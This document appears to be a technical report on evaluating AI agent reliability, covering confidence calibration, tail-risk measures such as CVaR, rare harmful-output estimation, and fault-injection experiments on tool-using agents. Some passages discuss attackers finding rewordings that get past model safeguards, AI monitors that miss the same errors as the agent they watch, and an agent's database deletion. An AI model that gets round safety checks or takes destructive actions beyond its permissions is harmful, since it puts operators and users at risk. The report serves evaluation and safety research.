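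Rabanser and colleagues measure confidence in three ways, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Calibration groups tasks by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its tasks that succeeded. The score is 1 minus the average gap, weighted by group size.
- Discrimination takes every pair of one successful and one failed task. The score is the share of pairs in which the successful task had the higher confidence.
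- The Brier score covers both. It is 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help an operator choose which tasks to give it, because any threshold would accept or reject them all. Another agent might report 65% on every success and 60% on every failure. Its calibration is poor, but an operator who has noticed the pattern can set the threshold at 62% and catch every failure. Poor calibration is therefore easier to fix than confidence that doesn't distinguish successes from failures, provided there are enough past results to learn from.

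Unfortunately, the progress has been in calibration, with Claude models doing particularly well on both benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues found that discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench's customer-service tasks but not on GAIA's more open-ended tasks, where it had got worse in some of the newest models. Calibration and discrimination also declined modestly on GAIA's harder tasks.

Dropping the faulty τ-bench tasks markedly improved the calibration scores, as it had the safety scores. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

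A bigger limitation for anyone using the abstention rule is that the agents rated their confidence after finishing each task, which is too late to stop an action such as issuing a refund. An evaluator of a deployed agent should ask for confidence just before each action that is hard to reverse, and calculate the same scores from those ratings.

High stakes also call for finer confidence ratings than models usually give. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a prompt with ten confidence classes, the highest of which covers 0.9 to 1.0. If a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold for answering is 0.99, which falls inside that class. Even when models give exact percentages, confidence this high is hard to check. An agent that reports 99% confidence but is right only 97% of the time makes three times as many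 errors as that figure implies, yet it still has about a one in five chance of making no more than one error in 100 independent tasks.

### Who sets the costs

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the system is used. Artificial Analysis (2025) defends penalizing wrong answers on factual questions but accepts that in other work, such as coding a new feature, an attempt that might fail can still be useful. Kalai and colleagues write that the ideal penalty might reflect real-world harm, but they consider this impractical because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. This objection is fair for a general benchmark but much weaker for a single deployed system, whose operator knows what it can do and who uses it.

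Operators have a reason to leave out costs that other people pay. Suppose a company gains $5 whenever its support agent answers a question correctly and loses $45 whenever the answer is wrong. The company profits on average if the agent answers only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. If each wrong answer also costs a customer $450, the total loss is $495 and the threshold should be 99%. When the agent is 95% likely to be right, the company gains an average of $2.50 per answer and customers lose $22.50. A cost matrix that included only the company's money would count this as a success.

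An evaluator can show the transfer by listing losses separately for the operator, its customers and anyone else affected, with a severity grade for any loss that is hard to price. Publishing the number of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions would also let the people who bear the losses apply their own weights.

### Rare disasters in an average

Even when every error has been priced, the average cost doesn't show how much losses vary. Suppose one system loses $50 on every task, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance per task of losing $500,000 and otherwise loses nothing. Both have an expected cost of $50 per task. Over 10,000 tasks, the first will lose exactly $500,000, which its operator can plan for. If the second system's losses are independent, it has a 37% chance of losing nothing, in which case it will appear to cost nothing, and a 26% chance of losing $1 million or more.

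The abstention rule has the same flaw, because it treats a loss of $500,000 as exactly 10,000 times as bad as a loss of $50. The larger loss is worse than that for a firm with $200,000 in the bank, since the firm would not survive to collect later gains. It may be wrong to weigh harm that no later gain can make up for, such as a death, against many small successes at all. An operator can set a hard limit on actions that risk such harm, however confident the agent is. An evaluator can report the worst outcomes separately, using a measure such as conditional value at risk, which is the average loss across a stated worst fraction of cases.

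## Estimating the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) comes from finance and insurance, which also use a simpler measure, value at risk (VaR). VaR is the loss that a stated share of cases do not exceed. If an agent's 95% VaR is $40, at least 95% of its runs lose $40 or less. Its 95% CVaR is the average loss across the worst 5% of runs, so unlike VaR, it reflects how bad those runs get.

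### Both measures on 1,000 runs

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 1,000 times and records what each run loses.

| Loss per run | Number of runs | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 950 | $0 |
| $10 | 40 | $400 |
| $100 | 9 | $900 |
| $10,000 | 1 | $10,000 |

The mean loss is $11,300 / 1,000 = $11.30. The 95% VaR is $0, because 950 runs lost nothing, and the 99% VaR is $10, because 990 runs lost $10 or less. Neither VaR would change if the largest loss were $10 million.

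CVaR would change. The worst 5% are the 50 runs that lost anything, and their average loss is $11,300 / 50 = $226. The worst 1% are ten runs, nine that lost $100 each and one that lost $10,000, and their average loss is $1,090.

Many papers define CVaR as the mean of all losses at or above the VaR. That formula gives the wrong answer on these runs. The 95% VaR is $0 and every run lost at least $0, so the formula averages all 1,000 runs instead of the worst 50 and gives $11.30, a twentieth of the correct figure. At the 99% level, it averages every loss of $10 or more and gives $226 instead of $1,090. The formula works when losses vary smoothly, but an agent's losses usually cluster at zero because most runs go well. Averaging only the losses above the VaR would give correct results for this table but not for some others. For example, if 960 runs had lost nothing, it would average 40 runs when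 the worst 5% is 50.

A definition that avoids the problem appears in Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*. It averages the VaR over every level from β, such as 95%, up to 100%:

CVaR_β = 1 / (1 − β) × ∫ VaR_p dp, for p from β to 1

With recorded losses, this means sorting them and averaging the worst (1 − β) × n, with a fractional weight for the last one if that number isn't whole. An equivalent formula is easier to put in a spreadsheet:

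CVaR_β = VaR_β + (average excess over VaR_β) / (1 − β)

The excess is the amount by which a run's loss exceeds the VaR, or zero if it doesn't. At the 99% level, nine runs have an excess of $90 and one has an excess of $9,990, so the average over all 1,000 runs is $10.80. Dividing that average by 0.01 and adding the $10 VaR gives $1,090.

### How much rests on a single run

If the largest loss had been $100 instead of $10,000, the average of the worst 1% would have been $100, so one run in 1,000 accounts for more than nine tenths of the $1,090. Even if such losses occur once in 1,000 runs on average, an evaluator who repeated the test would have a 37% chance of seeing none and reporting a worst-1% average of about $100 for the same agent.

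One occurrence in 1,000 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from 1 in 39,500 to 1 in 180. With the other losses held fixed, the worst-1% average could then be from about $120 to $5,600. A CVaR without an interval is nearly useless at this sample size. Evaluators often calculate the interval with a bootstrap, which redraws the recorded runs at random thousands of times and recalculates the figure each time. But a bootstrap can't produce a loss larger than the largest one on record, so it makes the system look safer than it is if the worst kind of failure hasn't happened yet.

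CVaR also depends on the mix of tasks. Adding 1,000 easy runs with no losses would double the worst 5% to 100 runs and halve their average loss to $113, although the agent would be just as dangerous.

### CVaR for language models

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, used CVaR to compare 11 language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three AI judges rated each answer, and the method combined their ratings into four scores from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. It then converted each score h to −log(1 − h), which grows very large as h approaches 1, and added up the four results. The CVaR is the average of this total over the worst 5% of prompts, which is about 45 of them. Five of the models show the pattern:

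| Model | Mean | CVaR (worst 5%) | 95% interval for CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 1.31 to 2.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 3.30 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 3.15 to 3.83 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 | 5.11 to 6.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 6.89 to 10.17 |

The paper's tables don't support its abstract's claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. Models whose means are within 10% of each other differ by less than 15% in CVaR. Replacing the mean with CVaR changes the order of only one pair among the 11 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and their intervals overlap. On this test, the mean would have been almost as useful as CVaR. That may not be true for agents, whose financial losses can be much more uneven than a judge's scores.

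Abhishek and colleagues print the "at or above" formula. This probably had little effect on their results, since the CVaRs are several times the means, which couldn't happen if the 95% quantile were zero. More seriously, they say that only the order of their scores is meaningful, which makes any average of them doubtful, including CVaR, as with severity levels. They also warn that a model can get a low score by refusing to answer. They suggest excluding any model whose CVaR exceeds a set limit, but the intervals overlap, so the limit would be hard to enforce on models close to it.

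### The rule of three

An evaluator who sees no failures in n independent runs can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, but can't conclude that it is zero. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean runs | Failure rate is probably below |
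|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

At $1 per run, supporting a target failure rate of one in 100,000 would cost $300,000, and supporting one in a billion would cost $3 billion. A single failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, so the one-in-100,000 target would then need about 474,000 runs.

Measuring a rate takes even more runs than showing that it is below some limit. The relative error of a count is about one divided by the square root of the count, so an error of 10% requires about 100 observed failures. For a failure rate of one in a billion, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of runs at about 100 billion.

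Rates this low matter because some systems are used so heavily. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). At that volume, a failure with a probability of one in a million would happen about 2,500 times a day. The same traffic supplies three billion trials in little more than a day, but only after release, when a failure may already have harmed someone. Those trials also help only if somebody can tell which answers were failures.

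### What testing cannot establish

Engineers of aircraft software ran into this limit decades ago. Their usual target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this target would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running continuously.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no statistical method avoids the need for this much testing. They found that models that extrapolate from the rate at which programmers find and fix bugs do not help. Running several separately written versions of a program and comparing their outputs does not help either, because the reliability calculation assumes that the versions fail independently, and confirming that assumption at such low failure rates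 would itself take an infeasible amount of testing.

The same objection applies to a second AI model that monitors an agent. If the agent makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 runs and the monitor misses one error in 1,000, a dangerous error goes uncaught once in a million runs only if the two fail independently. Models trained on similar data may well overlook the same cases. If the monitor misses half of the errors the agent actually makes, that happens once in 2,000 runs.

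*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that a failure-free record proves little about future reliability. If a program has run for t hours without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, it has only about an even chance of running another t hours without failing. This result assumes that all failure rates were equally likely at the outset. Other evidence, such as a proof about the code or a simple design, can justify more confidence, but a large language model offers little of either.

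### Rare outputs from repeated sampling

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal many times and then a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by giving five open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round the models' safeguards. The table compares 10,000 random samples per request with a single answer in which the model always chose the most likely next word.

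| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An evaluator who tried each request once would have rated Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as equally safe and missed most of the requests that can lead to harm. But this experiment used more than three million samples per model, and nearly all of them only confirmed that the model usually refuses.

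### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces this waste by drawing outputs from a second model, the proposal model, which is more likely to give the rare output. It then corrects for the difference with a weight:

estimated rate = average of h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if output x is harmful and 0 if not, p(x) is the probability that the tested model would produce x, and q(x) is the probability that the proposal model would.

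Suppose the tested model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples, and the proposal model gives each such answer 1,000 times as often, so one in ten of its samples is harmful. In 500 samples from the proposal model, about 50 will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 1 in 10,000, which matches the true rate. An evaluator who took 500 samples from the tested model instead would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

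Angell and colleagues found that this method matched estimates from 10,000 plain samples per request while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. When they measured how often two models flattered users or made up facts, it was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size.

The comparison doesn't confirm the smallest estimates, because it excluded the requests where failures are rarest, those for which 10,000 plain samples produced no harmful answer. Some of the paper's estimates are as low as five in a trillion, about 20 million times smaller than the lowest rate the plain samples could measure. The method also requires the tested model's weights, which companies rarely give to outside evaluators.

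Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling on much rarer events whose true probability they could calculate another way. A typical event was a particular token (a word or part of a word) appearing somewhere in a short text. For GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, they studied 60 events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 15 of the truth, which is crude but enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion.

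The method's advantage over plain sampling depends heavily on how rare the event is. For single tokens rarer than 1 in 10 million, it was over 800 times as efficient on average, even counting the computation used to train the proposal model. When the event required three different tokens in a set order, the method was at most 35 times as efficient, though those events were also more common. For events more common than about 1 in 10,000, plain sampling was more efficient.

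### When the proposal model misses a failure

Importance sampling can go badly wrong without any visible sign. Suppose the tested model gives two kinds of harmful answer, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000, for a total rate of 1 in 10,000. The proposal model gives the first kind in 10% of its samples but the second only as often as the tested model does. In 500 samples, the evaluator will almost certainly see many answers of the first kind and none of the second, and will estimate a rate of 1 in 20,000, half the true rate. About one time in 40, an answer of the second kind will appear, and its weight of 1 will raise the estimate to about 1 in 490, roughly 20 times too high.

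These errors cancel out over many repetitions, so the method is unbiased even though almost every individual estimate is wrong. Yang and colleagues point out that the standard check, which measures how uneven the observed weights are, can give a good result even when the sample is missing a whole kind of failure.

Liu and colleagues sample from the tested model itself, without a proposal model. Their method pauses at several points to sort the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies the likeliest ones, drops some of the others and adjusts the weights so that the total probability stays the same. Suppose 2 of 100 unfinished answers seem likely to fail. Together they carry 2% of the probability, so if the method turns them into 50 copies, each copy counts for 0.04%. Poor sorting makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it. Evaluators might be able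 to do the same with agents if they can copy the whole test environment partway through a run.

An estimate of exactly zero deserves suspicion. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested estimation methods on small models, using events with true rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Some methods often returned zero because their search never hit the rare event, while another tended to overestimate. The best method depended on the penalty for each kind of error. An evaluator looking for catastrophic risks may reasonably prefer an overestimate, but should disclose that preference.

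### Extreme value theory

The methods so far estimate how often a given request leads to failure. A deployed model receives many different requests, and most of the risk may come from a few that nobody tested. Extreme value theory extrapolates from the largest values in a sample to larger ones that haven't occurred. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The theory relies on the fact that the tails of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes.

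Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used it to predict how risky the riskiest request in a large deployment would be. For each test request they calculated p, the probability of a harmful output. They then fitted a straight line to the ten riskiest requests, with the logarithm of the number of requests on one axis and −log(−log p) on the other. If the riskiest request's probability is written as 10^−k, the line implies that k shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in the number of requests.

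For example, suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. At that rate, it should shrink to 2.67 at 10,000 requests and 1.78 at 100,000, which gives a forecast of 10^−1.78, or 1.7%. The forecast is sensitive to the data. If the riskiest of the 1,000 had a p of 10^−4.5 instead, the forecast for 100,000 would be 0.3%.

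When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their misuse settings, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample. To save computation, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence in most of these experiments, although a model could give the same information in other words. A smaller experiment that sampled full answers also produced good forecasts.

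Importance sampling can estimate the chance of any harmful answer, rather than of the stand-in sentence alone, and Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches. If F(τ) is the share of requests whose risk is at or below a threshold τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is 1 − F(τ)^n. They estimated F from 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests and accurately predicted the worst case in the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test, because the second group was only about 2.3 times the size of the first. The set also contained 25 versions of each of 309 requests, so a random split would have put versions of nearly every request in both groups.

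### Keeping CVaR below a limit

An operator may want to keep the tail within a limit as well as measure it. Chen and colleagues do this by choosing how strictly to filter a model's answers. Their method, conformal tail-risk control, works in four steps:

1. Generate several answers to each of a set of prompts. An automatic scorer and human raters then rate how harmful each answer is.
2. For each possible cut-off on the automatic score, keep only the answers below it and record the worst human rating for each prompt.
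3. Calculate the CVaR of those worst ratings across the prompts, with an upper confidence limit.
4. Choose the loosest cut-off for which that limit, and the limit for every stricter cut-off, is within the target.

In use, the system generates answers until one scores below the cut-off. The guarantee holds even if the automatic scorer is poor, because the human ratings determine the cut-off. A poor scorer rejects more good answers, so the system has to generate more before one passes. If one answer in four passes, it generates four on average.

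The paper tested this on 10,000 prompts with answers from Llama 2 7B. It used an existing toxicity model in place of human raters and deliberately biased versions of that model as the automatic scorers. CVaR stayed within the target in each setting. But the most extreme tail it tested was the worst 10%, which is far less extreme than one in 100,000. The theory also assumes that harm has a known maximum, as a rating scale does. The harm from an agent's mistakes may have no such maximum, in which case a few thousand prompts without a failure can't rule out a loss large enough to dominate the average.

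### Inputs, judges and actions

All of these estimates assume that the test inputs resemble the ones the system will receive, and small differences can matter a lot. Angell and colleagues had another model reword their requests without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was five in a trillion, but for the worst of 25 rewordings it was 1.5 in 1,000. Attackers look for such wordings and adapt when one stops working. Neither a forecast from ordinary traffic nor a conformal guarantee covers kinds of input absent from the data.

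The judge's errors also matter more as failures become rarer. If real failures occur once in 100,000 outputs and a judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, about 100 of every 101 flags will be false. This could affect the repeated-sampling results too. With 10,000 samples per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer to 63% of requests, even if the model had refused every time. People can catch these false flags with fairly little work by checking the flagged outputs, since there are few of them. Finding failures that the judge missed is much harder, because they are among the millions of outputs it passed.

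Agents raise further difficulties. Angell and colleagues tested single answers from models that did not reason at length first, and they only sketch how to extend the method to conversations. An importance weight is a product of probability ratios, one for each token, so small differences between the two models compound over a long run. If the proposal model makes each token 1% more likely, the probabilities of a 1,000-token run differ by a factor of about 21,000.

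A score for the agent's text is also a poor measure of the damage its actions cause. In the Replit deletion, the damage depended on which database the command reached. To get losses worth including in a CVaR, an evaluator has to run the agent in an environment with realistic permissions and data, and compare the accounts and records before and after each run.

An operator can sometimes limit the worst losses without knowing how often they would happen. In the example of 1,000 runs, a control that stopped any run from losing more than $100 would reduce the worst-1% average from $1,090 to $100. A test of an unprotected agent would produce the same $100 average if it missed the one large loss. The evaluator can't tell these cases apart from the average alone, so they should try to make the agent exceed the limit and see whether the control stops it.

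## Injecting faults to see how an agent degrades

Fault injection means causing faults on purpose, under controlled conditions, and observing the response. It lets an evaluator see what an agent does when a tool breaks without waiting for a real failure. Chaos engineering applies fault injection to a whole system to test a stated expectation of how the system will behave.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) traces fault injection to Netflix, whose engineers built a set of tools called the Simian Army to cause failures in the live service. The best known, Chaos Monkey, shuts down servers at random. This let engineers check whether the service could lose a server without viewers noticing, and find weaknesses when they were ready to fix them.

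### Planning an experiment on an agent

Suppose a shop wants to know how its refund agent copes when the payment tool is unreliable. The experiment has six steps:

1. Define normal behaviour in numbers. Without faults, the agent resolves 184 of 200 test claims correctly and never pays a claim twice.
2. Write down an expectation. If 10% of calls to the payment tool time out, the agent should resolve at most 10 percentage points fewer claims and still pay none twice.
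3. Choose the faults and how long each one lasts. A timeout might affect one call, several in a row, or every call until someone repairs the tool.
4. Limit the damage. The agent gets a test payment account, a copy of the customer database and a switch that stops the run.
5. Run every claim with and without the fault, and keep everything else the same.
6. Compare the two sets of runs, claim by claim, with the expectation.

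In *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, AWS recommends written acceptance criteria for each fault scenario, covering which fallback the system should switch to, how much degradation is acceptable and how long recovery may take. It also recommends running these experiments at least monthly. Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri (2025), in *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering*, note that existing tools can run a planned experiment automatically, but people still have to plan it and fix the problems it reveals. They propose using language models for both tasks.

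Netflix injected faults into its live service. But an agent's mistakes may be harder to undo than a dropped video stream, so a test environment is the better place to start.

The fifth step is difficult because an agent may take a different path on each run, even without a fault. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) handles this by recording every tool response in a clean run, then rerunning the task with one response changed. If the agent repeats an earlier call, it gets the recorded response, while new calls go to the real tools. Developers can also replay the same fault after a fix. On the weakest of five agents, which used a Llama model, automatic retries raised the number of timeout tests passed from 3 of 10 to 10 of 10.

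For the last step, suppose the refund agent resolves 170 of the 200 claims when the payment tool is unreliable. It fails on 18 claims that it resolved before and resolves 4 that it failed before, a net loss of 14 claims, or 7 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 2.5 to 11.5 points, so the test has not yet shown that the loss is below 10 points. But one double payment would refute the expectation.

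### MCP-Injector

Choosing which faults to inject is largely a matter of judgment. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tried to base the choice on real problems. They collected public discussions of bugs and code changes from 1,774 open-source projects that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface through which agents call tools. GPT-4o sorted 57,240 of these threads by the type and duration of the failure. Most did not describe a failure, so the final mix of faults is based on 13,824 threads.

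Their software, MCP-Injector, sits between the agent and its tools and can cause six types of fault.

| Fault | What the injector does | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | Returns an error message instead of a result | 71.2% |
| Incorrect output | Replaces about a third of the words with random values | 13.7% |
| Silent drop | Never responds | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | Returns the wrong type of data | 4.0% |
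| Delayed response | Waits 30 seconds | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake | Changes a character in about 8% of the words | 1.4% |

Each fault also has a schedule. Permanent faults (91.3% of the mix) affect every call once they start, intermittent faults (8.0%) come and go over several calls, and transient faults (0.75%) affect a single call and then disappear. Iannillo and colleagues call this mix a stress profile, because people are more likely to report a bug that keeps happening than one that goes away on its own. The mix reflects how often people reported each kind of fault, so it can't show how often tools fail in use.

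In practice, the experiment tested almost only permanent faults. Of the 1,905 faults the injector fired, nine were transient or intermittent. This is partly because a permanent fault fires again at every call, and partly because the injector triggered intermittent faults much less often than the reports implied it should.

The experiment combined 25 tasks, two models, three agent frameworks and three random seeds under three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs. In the first, the agent used its tools directly. In the second, the injector was in place but changed nothing, as a check that the injector itself did no harm. In the third, the injector added faults. An AI judge, GPT-4o mini, scored each completed run five times from 0 to 10, and the analysis used the median score.

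Faults reduced the average task-completion score by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23. Yet 93% of the runs with faults still finished, compared with 98% when the injector was idle. Among tasks that finished under both conditions, the score still fell by 57%, so an operator who monitored only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the loss.

In 55 of the 450 runs set up to inject faults, no fault was triggered, often because the agent never called a tool. Excluding these runs increases the drop to 67%. Both figures are worth reporting. The drop across all 450 runs measures how an unreliable environment affects the agent given its usual behavior. The 67% figure is closer to the effect of encountering a fault, although the agent's choices partly determine which runs are included.

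### What the score rewards

A permanent fault in this experiment applied to every tool, so in most runs the agent got only faulty responses from its first call on. It had no way to recover the missing data. The best it could do was answer from memory or tell the user that its tools weren't working.

The judge gave 0 on every measure to an agent that explained it couldn't query its map tool and offered to try another approach. Another agent lost access to its conference listings, answered from memory and scored 9.4. Its answer was accurate, but a user asking about upcoming conferences might reasonably want to know that the agent hadn't been able to look them up.

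Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that such scoring does not distinguish sensible adaptation from failure to use the tools. The drop from 8.08 to 3.23 therefore measures lost task quality and is weak evidence of whether the agents failed gracefully. An evaluator can avoid the problem by writing down the best achievable response to each fault before the test. If every tool is down, an agent that clearly reports this should get full marks.

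### Model size and framework

The two models were gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, open-weight models from OpenAI with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", is stronger than its evidence. The larger model kept almost exactly the same share of its fault-free score as the smaller one, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.39 to 0.37, so either model could have a large advantage. On a fault-free score of about 8, a difference of 0.37 would be worth roughly three points.

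The larger model also finished fewer runs under faults (91.1%, compared with 95.6%), but about half of that gap existed without faults. When it did finish, its answers scored slightly higher. Both models had a 16,000-token context limit, which may have hurt the larger one more because it wrote longer outputs. The two models scored about equally well without faults, so on these tasks the larger one had little extra capability that could have helped.

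Each of the three frameworks runs the model in a loop and passes tool results back to it. One comes with MCP-Bench, the benchmark the tasks come from, and plans a batch of tool calls in every round. The others are OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangChain.

| | MCP-Bench loop | OpenAI Agents SDK | LangChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs finished under faults, 20B model | 95% | 95% | 97% |
| Runs finished under faults, 120B model | 91% | 88% | 95% |
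| Extra points lost compared with LangChain | 0.93 | 0.84 | – |
| Average faults per run | 8.6 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| After a fault: called another tool | 68% | 33% | 33% |
| After a fault: called the same tool again | 21% | 18% | 24% |
| After a fault: stopped calling tools and answered | 11% | 49% | 44% |

LangChain did best, but barely beyond what chance could explain. The interval for its advantage over the MCP-Bench loop runs from 0.01 to 1.86 points, and its advantage over OpenAI's framework could be zero. Iannillo and colleagues call the framework effect suggestive. They also suggest that frameworks matter more than model size. That doesn't follow from these data, because the interval for model size includes effects larger than either framework's.

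The ranking might also change with a different kind of fault. The MCP-Bench loop usually switched to another tool, which was pointless when every tool was broken but might have been the best response if only one had been. The reasoning this loop recorded for the 120B model suggests a more general weakness. The model did not work out whether an error was permanent or temporary in any of the examined traces, and its longest series of retries on a failing tool was 12.

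### ReliabilityBench

Tools don't fail in isolation. Users phrase requests in unexpected ways, and the same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Gupta combines these in a reliability surface:

R(k, ε, λ) = average over tasks of the probability that all k runs succeed

Here k is the number of repeated runs, ε is how heavily the evaluator rewords the task, and λ is the level of injected faults. Repeated runs can distinguish agents that score the same on a single run. Suppose two agents each succeed on 90% of runs. One always solves the same 90% of tasks, so its R is 0.90 for any k. The other has a 90% chance on every task, independently each time, so its R falls to 0.81 for two runs and 0.35 for ten.

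The experiment covered only a small part of this surface. It used 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, with two runs of each, three levels of rewording and two levels of faults. At the higher fault level, 17.5% of tool calls failed or returned altered data. It tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both from 2024 or early 2025. A program checked the final state of each system, for example whether the right passenger had a confirmed booking, so the results didn't depend on an AI judge.

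Gupta also compared two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, while Reflexion also has the agent reflect on its failures and revise its approach. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67%). Gupta concludes that simpler agents are more robust and that reflection may worsen the effects of faults.

That is possible, but the evidence is thin. The 95% interval for the difference in recovery runs from about −3 to 31 points. Gupta also reports that faults reduced reliability by 7.5 points for ReAct and 10.0 for Reflexion, but the paper reports exactly the same drops for rewording the tasks. In a separate test of mixed faults, agents passed 77 of 80 runs, which is hard to reconcile with drops that large. The same test also produced the finding that rate limits, which reject calls that come too fast, are the most damaging fault. Agents passed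 75 of 80 runs with rate limits alone, two fewer than with mixed faults.

### Faults in the model's own responses

An agent also depends on the connection to its language model, and that can fail too. AgentChaos, which Tan and colleagues introduced in a 2026 paper, intercepts the model's responses before they reach the rest of the agent. It can replace a response with an error, delay it until it times out, empty it, cut it off, garble it or put it in the wrong format. Each fault can affect either the text or the tool call, on one of four schedules:

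- single: the first matching response only
- burst: the first three responses
- intermittent: each response with a probability of 30%
- persistent: every response

These choices give 48 configurations. Another 17 combine faults or place them at a particular point in the run. The code for IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos* excludes tasks from the scores if the fault never fired.

The table gives the average loss on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, in percentage points of problems solved at the first attempt.

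| Model | MapCoder | EvoMAC | AutoGen | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6 | 18.5 | 19.4 | 24.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 23.5 | 21.4 | 18.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.5 | 19.9 | 15.4 | 17.7 |
| Seed-1.8 | 46.8 | 20.6 | 20.0 | 19.1 |

MapCoder was clearly the most fragile with every model. It is a pipeline of separate agents that plan, write and debug the code, so a bad plan can ruin every later step. According to AgentChaos, a single early fault reduced the success of pipeline systems by up to 83.9 points.

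The table shows that one design was much more fragile than the others whichever model it used. The developers go further and claim that the four systems rank in the same order with all four models, so that a system's design determines how robust it is. But the order changes in their own table, where EvoMAC lost the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most with the other three models.

A fifth system, Mini-SE, lost only 0.87 points, but it was tested on a different and harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. A system can't lose more points than it scored without faults, so this small loss means little unless that score is known.

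### Why two tests of the same property disagree

Rabanser and colleagues also injected faults, and most of their 15 models were hardly affected. They measured fault robustness as accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without them, capped at 1. Scores were close to 1 on τ-bench's customer-service tasks and high on GAIA. The same calculation on MCP-Injector's average scores gives 3.23 / 8.08 = 0.40.

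| | Rabanser and colleagues | Iannillo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How long faults lasted | Each call had a fresh chance of a fault | Over 99% of injected faults were permanent |
| How common they were | 20% of calls, before automatic retries | At least one in 88% of runs, usually at every call |
| Types | 90% errors, rate limits and timeouts | 71% explicit errors, 19% bad content, 10% delays and silent drops |
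| Models | 15 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B |
| Scoring | Right or wrong | 0 to 10, by an AI judge |

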